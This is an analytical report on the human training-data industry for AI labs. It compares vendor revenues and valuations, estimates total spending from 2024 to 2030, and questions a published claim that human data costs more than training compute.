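Snorkel AI sold data-labelling software until 2025, when it switched to selling finished datasets. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation* that tens of thousands of experts write its training tasks and that it also sells rubrics and simulated environments. Snorkel's chief executive, Alex Ratner, said in September 2026 that its run rate was $375 million. AfterQuery also sells datasets written by professionals.

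Ooak, a Paris startup, mainly sells records of past work. It licenses email, chats, documents and code from companies with 50 to 500 employees and turns them into environments for American labs. *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate* (Dina, 2026) reports that Ooak passed a run rate of $100 million by December 2026 after raising only $3.7 million. The figure is based on average monthly revenue over two months, so it represents about $17 million in sales, and a few large orders could account for much of that. Ooak had signed up about 70 companies and pays $50,000 to $1 million per deal, or more for especially rare data.

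### What investors paid for a dollar of revenue

Investors valued Mercor at $10 billion in October 2025, when the investment firm Felicis led a $350 million round, and at $20 billion in November 2026. The second round totalled $750 million, but some of this went to employees who sold shares. Riley notes that Mercor has not disclosed how much.

Mercor told investors in July 2026 that it already had at least one written offer at the $20 billion price, so investors probably had in mind a figure close to its June run rate of $2 billion. The price is 10 times that run rate and about 7 times Sacra's estimate of $3 billion for the end of October.

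The same delay affects Mercor's earlier $2 billion valuation, which became public in February 2025. The Information dates that financing to autumn 2024, when Mercor's run rate was still below $35 million. Investors who agreed to the price then valued the company at more than 57 times its run rate, well over twice the multiple when the valuation was announced.

Snorkel's $3.5 billion valuation was up from $1.3 billion in its previous round, which it announced in *Building the AI data development platform for specialized AI*. Ratner did not specify whether the $375 million run rate was gross or net, but it is most likely gross because Snorkel pays its experts out of what customers spend.

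Asplund puts valuations in this industry at about 30 times net revenue. Mercor's multiple was close to that in April 2026, but only because the calculation divides a valuation from six months earlier by that month's net run rate, which Augment's *Handshake* puts at $300 million to $400 million. micro1's $500 million valuation was only about 5 times its net revenue at that time, if it kept 35% of its $300 million gross run rate.

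Investors in the autumn 2026 rounds valued all three companies at 7 to 10 times gross revenue, close to Turing's multiple of 7 in early 2025. Mercor's multiple had halved since October 2025 because its revenue grew faster than its valuation. The table's net multiples for Mercor are estimates based on applying its gross margin for the period to its gross run rate.

| Company and valuation | Revenue figure | Multiple of gross revenue | Multiple of net revenue |
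|---|---|---|---|
| micro1, $500 million, September 2025 | $50 million run rate, September 2025 | 10 | not known |
| micro1, $4 billion, September 2026 | $500 million gross run rate, August 2026; $150–200 million net | 8 | 20–27 |
| Snorkel, $3.5 billion, September 2026 | $375 million run rate, September 2026, probably gross | 9 | not known |
| Mercor, $10 billion, October 2025 | about $500 million gross run rate, September 2025 | 20 | about 74 |
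| Mercor, $20 billion, November 2026 | $2 billion gross run rate, June 2026 | 10 | about 30 |
| Mercor, $20 billion, November 2026 | $3 billion gross run rate, October 2026, Sacra's estimate | 7 | about 20 |

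## How much do these companies add to estimates of total spending on human data?

Including Turing and Invisible raises a 2024 spending estimate based on Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor by about 15%. For mid-2026, including Turing, Invisible, Handshake, micro1 and Snorkel raises the estimate by more than 50%. The known vendors' combined revenue was about $2.4 billion in 2024, and their combined run rate had reached about $7 billion by mid-2026.

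### The published totals

Few published totals come with a stated method. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* (Zhu and Kang, 2025) is the main exception. Zhu and Kang compared the total estimated 2024 revenue of major data-labelling companies with the total computing cost of training top models released that year, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. They named Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox as examples of the companies, but not Turing or Invisible. The revenue total was about 3.1 times the computing total. They also calculated that data-labelling costs had grown 88-fold since 2023, while computing costs had grown only 1.3-fold.

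Will Depue, in *A Stargate for Data* (2026), estimates spending across all vendors at roughly $7 billion a year, excluding the labs' in-house work. Bersin, in *Handshake Acquires Uplimit*, puts the market at over $7 billion, growing by 25 to 30% a year. Neither gives a method for the $7 billion figure. The two figures may have a common origin, so their agreement is weak evidence.

The labs' budgets are a partial check on these estimates. ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion in 2025 on experts and on reinforcement learning environments (simulated workplaces). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, cites a report in The Information that Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments in the year after September 2025. These figures are planned or discussed spending by only two customers, but they show that a market of several billion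 dollars is plausible.

### Adding up 2024

Scale and Surge dominated the market in 2024. Scale reported 2024 revenue of $870 million, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026). Sacra's *Surge AI* estimates Surge's annualized revenue at $1.2 billion, mostly from about 12 labs, though Surge may have billed less over the full year. SiliconANGLE (2025), drawing on a Reuters report, puts Surge's annual revenue at more than $1 billion.

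Turing's revenue was probably about $170 million and Invisible's was $134 million. Mercor had about $10 million in revenue, micro1 had at most $7 million, and Handshake had not yet started selling expert data. The total is about $2.4 billion.

Turing and Invisible together account for $304 million of this, adding 15% to the $2.08 billion from Scale, Surge and Mercor. If Turing's revenue was as high as $200 million and Surge's as low as $1 billion, they would add 18%. Leaving the two companies out of a 2024 estimate therefore causes a modest error, comparable to the uncertainty about Surge's revenue alone.

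The range for what AI developers spent is wider, because some of this revenue came from other customers and some vendors are missing from the sum. The low total below excludes a quarter of Scale's revenue and 28% of Invisible's as work for other customers, and $120 million of Turing's as ordinary staffing. The high total includes all of this revenue and adds $300 million for missing vendors. The Scale share and the $300 million are assumptions, not reported figures.

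| Vendor | Low, 2024 ($ million) | High, 2024 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | 650 | 870 |
| Surge AI | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Turing | 50 | 200 |
| Invisible | 97 | 134 |
| Mercor | 7 | 10 |
| micro1 | 0 | 7 |
| Labelbox and other vendors | 0 | 300 |
| Total | about 1,800 | about 2,700 |

In the low case, Turing and Invisible add only 9% to the larger vendors' total.

### Why spending did not grow 88-fold

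Vendors' revenue cannot have grown 88-fold to about $2.1 billion in 2024, because the 2023 total would then have been only $24 million, and Scale alone earned far more than that. Sacra's *Scale AI* puts the company's run rate at $760 million in 2023, up 162% in a year. The conversion formula gives revenue of about $490 million for that year. This may be somewhat high, since Scale told Forbes that it had brought in $2.5 billion in its history, which leaves about $650 million for all the years before 2024. But even a much lower figure for Scale would rule out a 2023 total of $24 million.

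Zhu and Kang attribute the 88-fold growth factor largely to Mercor, which reportedly went from $1 million to $100 million in annualized revenue faster than any company before it. But Mercor did not reach $100 million until March 2025, and even a $99 million increase would have been small next to Scale's revenue. A factor that large is possible only if the 2023 total left out most of the market.

Growth was probably closer to twofold. Invisible's revenue rose about 2.2-fold in 2024, and Scale's rose about 1.8-fold if the 2023 estimate is right. The whole market's growth can't be calculated because there is no good 2023 figure for Surge.

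### Current figures for Scale and Surge

Scale had its best year in 2025, but its revenue of just under $1 billion was less than half of the $2 billion it had forecast before the Meta deal. Heath (2026), in *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal*, reports that Scale reached a run rate of $1 billion and signed more than half of the year's contracts in a single quarter. According to Sacra, its run rate was already "nearly $1B" in August 2024, so the business had hardly grown in more than a year. About $1 billion is therefore a reasonable estimate for mid-2026 too, although no newer figure seems to be public.

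The evidence for Surge is weaker. *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) gives revenue of $1.4 billion for 2025 but doesn't identify a source, and Sacra's profile has no figure after 2024. Growth from $1.2 billion to $1.4 billion would be slow for a company that gained customers from Scale, so Surge could well be larger by now.

### Adding up mid-2026

Mercor, Handshake, micro1 and Snorkel had a combined run rate of about $3.9 billion in mid-2026. To reach Depue's $7 billion, other vendors would have to account for about $3.1 billion. The latest figures for Surge, Scale, Turing and Invisible add up to $2.9 billion, which leaves about $200 million. Prolific, which supplies vetted people whom customers can select by demographic group, would more than cover that. *Surge AI revenue, growth, and valuation* (Asplund, 2026) links to a profile that puts Prolific's revenue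 at $350 million a year.

| Vendor | Latest figure ($ million) | Date and kind |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | 2,000 | June 2026, run rate |
| Surge AI | 1,400 | 2025, reported revenue |
| Scale AI | about 1,000 | 2025, yearly revenue |
| Handshake's AI business | about 1,000 | June 2026, run rate |
| micro1 | 500 | August 2026, run rate |
| Snorkel | 375 | September 2026, run rate |
| Prolific | 350 | 2026, estimate |
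| Turing | 300 | end of 2024, run rate |
| Invisible | about 195 | end of 2024, run rate if growth was steady |
| Total | about 7,100 | |

The $7 billion estimate is therefore credible as a combined run rate, but the match doesn't independently confirm it. Depue mentions the rumour that Mercor's revenue was $2 billion, so he may have added up the same figures.

Turing, Invisible, Handshake, micro1 and Snorkel add almost $2.4 billion to the $4.4 billion from Mercor, Surge and Scale, an increase of 54%. Most of that comes from Handshake and micro1. Turing and Invisible add only 11%, but their figures are by far the oldest in the table.

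Labs paid less than $7 billion over the twelve months to June 2026. Mercor billed $614 million in the first half of 2026 and less than $361 million in the second half of 2025, so its revenue for the year was under $975 million, less than half its June run rate. If Handshake and micro1 also billed about half their run rates, the total for the year was about $5.4 billion.

For calendar 2025 the total was lower still, at about $3.4 billion. That includes $1.4 billion for Surge, about $1 billion for Scale, $361 million for Mercor, $100 million for Handshake and about $40 million for micro1. The remaining $500 million is for Turing and Invisible, assuming they only maintained their pace from the end of 2024.

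OpenAI's planned $1 billion would be about 30% of that $3.4 billion, a plausible share for one of the largest buyers. Bersin's growth rate fits less well, because a $7 billion market in 2026 that had grown 30% a year would have been $4.1 billion in 2024, far above even the high total for that year.

These totals use gross revenue. Replacing Handshake's gross figure with its net run rate of nearly $300 million would cut the total by about $700 million, even though the labs' spending would be the same. If contractors across the industry receive two thirds of gross revenue, then at a $7.1 billion run rate they get about $4.7 billion a year and the vendors keep about $2.4 billion.

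### What makes the 2026 total too high or too low

Counting these companies' sales to customers other than labs makes estimates of total spending on human data too high. Scale is the most important case, with customers including the accounting firm EY, Mayo Clinic and the US Department of War (Estrada, 2026, *Meta-backed Scale AI hires former Spotify CFO Paul Vogel*). After the Meta deal, Scale shifted its investment from data labelling to building AI applications for companies and government agencies. Dennis Cinelli, its finance chief at the time, said that revenue from applications had doubled between the first and second halves of 2025 and would eventually be the company's main source of income (Newsio, 2025).

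Cinelli also said that Scale's data business had grown every month since the deal, so labs have not stopped buying. According to Simplify's *Scale AI*, Meta has pledged to spend an amount each year through 2030 that equals nearly half of Scale's sales by Forbes' estimate. So customers other than AI developers account for at most a little over half of Scale's revenue.

Customers other than model makers supplied 9% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, equivalent to $180 million of its run rate. If about half of Scale's revenue and $120 million of Turing's are also excluded, the deduction from vendors' total revenue could reach $800 million. According to 茄子, Mercor expects less than a third of its revenue to come from model makers by 2030, so the deduction will probably grow and vendors' total revenue will become a worse measure of what labs spend.

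Subcontracting also inflates the total. Suppose a lab pays one vendor $10 million for a project, and that vendor pays a second vendor $6 million to supply the experts. The two vendors report $16 million in revenue between them, but the lab spent only $10 million. Vendors don't publish how much they buy from one another, so the size of this error is unknown.

The table's figures come from different dates, so some may be too high for mid-year and others too low. micro1's $500 million is from August. If it grew steadily from $300 million in April, its pace in June was about $390 million, and the table overstates its mid-year pace by about $110 million. The figures for Turing and Invisible are about eighteen months too old, and if both companies have doubled since then, the total is $500 million too low. Any growth at Surge in 2026 would add to that shortfall.

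The total is too low because it leaves out some vendors, including Labelbox, AfterQuery and most vendors outside the United States.

These corrections suggest that AI developers were paying vendors at an annual rate of $6 billion to $8 billion in mid-2026. The rate may have risen since. Using Sacra's October estimates of $3 billion for Mercor and $1 billion for micro1 would add $1.5 billion.

AI labs also spend money on human data internally. Their employees write and grade training data, and some labs collect material themselves, as Anthropic did when it scanned books. No public figure for this spending seems to exist, so total spending on human data exceeds spending on vendors by an unknown amount.

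### How large the market might be by 2030

Depue expects labs to spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030, because they are running out of useful public text and will have to buy or commission more of their data. To reach that level from $7 billion in 2026, spending would have to nearly double every year.

Other figures give much lower totals. Bersin's upper growth rate of 30% would give about $20 billion in 2030. OpenAI planned to spend $8 billion by then, and if that were still 30% of the market, the total would be about $27 billion. But OpenAI's plan dates from 2025, before most of the growth at Mercor and Handshake, so it may be too low.

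Some of the increase would come from higher pay. ForkLog reports that nearly 10% of Labelbox's contractors earned more than $120 an hour, and that rates for top experts were expected to reach $150 to $250 within eighteen months.

### Does human data cost more than compute?

Zhu and Kang's ratio of 3.1 compares two quantities with different scopes. For data, they counted a whole year of vendors' revenue, which includes data for failed experiments and for models that labs never released. For compute, they counted only the final training runs that directly produce released models. They state this limit in their footnotes, but the result depends on it.

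If the vendor total was about $2.1 billion, the 3.1 ratio of vendor to compute spending implies a compute total of about $670 million. Adding Turing and Invisible would raise the ratio to about 3.6. Counting a lab's whole research spending instead of only its final training runs would change the ratio far more.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. The press reported $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI had spread the research cost over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumes it was spread over two years, so it counts $2 billion for research in 2024. Even without that adjustment, the total would be $4 billion, well above the high estimate of $2.7 billion for what all AI developers paid all vendors that year.

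*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs made up 9.6% of research and development computing costs at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. If one of these shares held for all the models in Zhu and Kang's sum, counting all research and development compute would lower the ratio of human data costs to compute costs from 3.1 to between 0.3 and 0.7.

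Even when only final training runs are counted, including GPT-4.5 would lower the ratio from 3.1 to about 2. OpenAI probably trained the model between May and September 2024 but released it in 2025, so a list of models released in 2024 omits it. Epoch AI's estimates for the training run range from 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Using the geometric mean of each range gives a cost of about $390 million.

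Zhu and Kang also compare data and computing costs for two individual models. MiniMax-M1 used about $500,000 of computing for its reinforcement learning and about 140,000 training samples. At an assumed $100 per sample, the data would cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, used $360 of computing and 600 annotations that they value at $60,000, or about 167 times as much.

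The $100 price is the weak point, because a developer can generate samples with another model instead of paying people to write them. Zhu and Kang acknowledge this for MiniMax, and point out that data would still cost more than computing in both examples even if their prices were ten times too high. The hypothetical $14 million for data is 28 times the cost of one training stage, but only a tenth of the $141 million MiniMax spent on research and development computing in the year to September 2025.

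Their ratio is more useful for the narrower question of what it costs to train one more model when the developer already knows how. In that case data may well cost more than computing, though the developer can reuse a dataset for its next model but has to pay for computing again.

Compute budgets have since grown. According to The Decoder, OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on model training in 2026, more than four times the vendors' combined run rate of $7 billion. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's total computing commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion, so the $1 billion OpenAI planned to spend on experts and environments that year was equal to about 6% of its computing budget.
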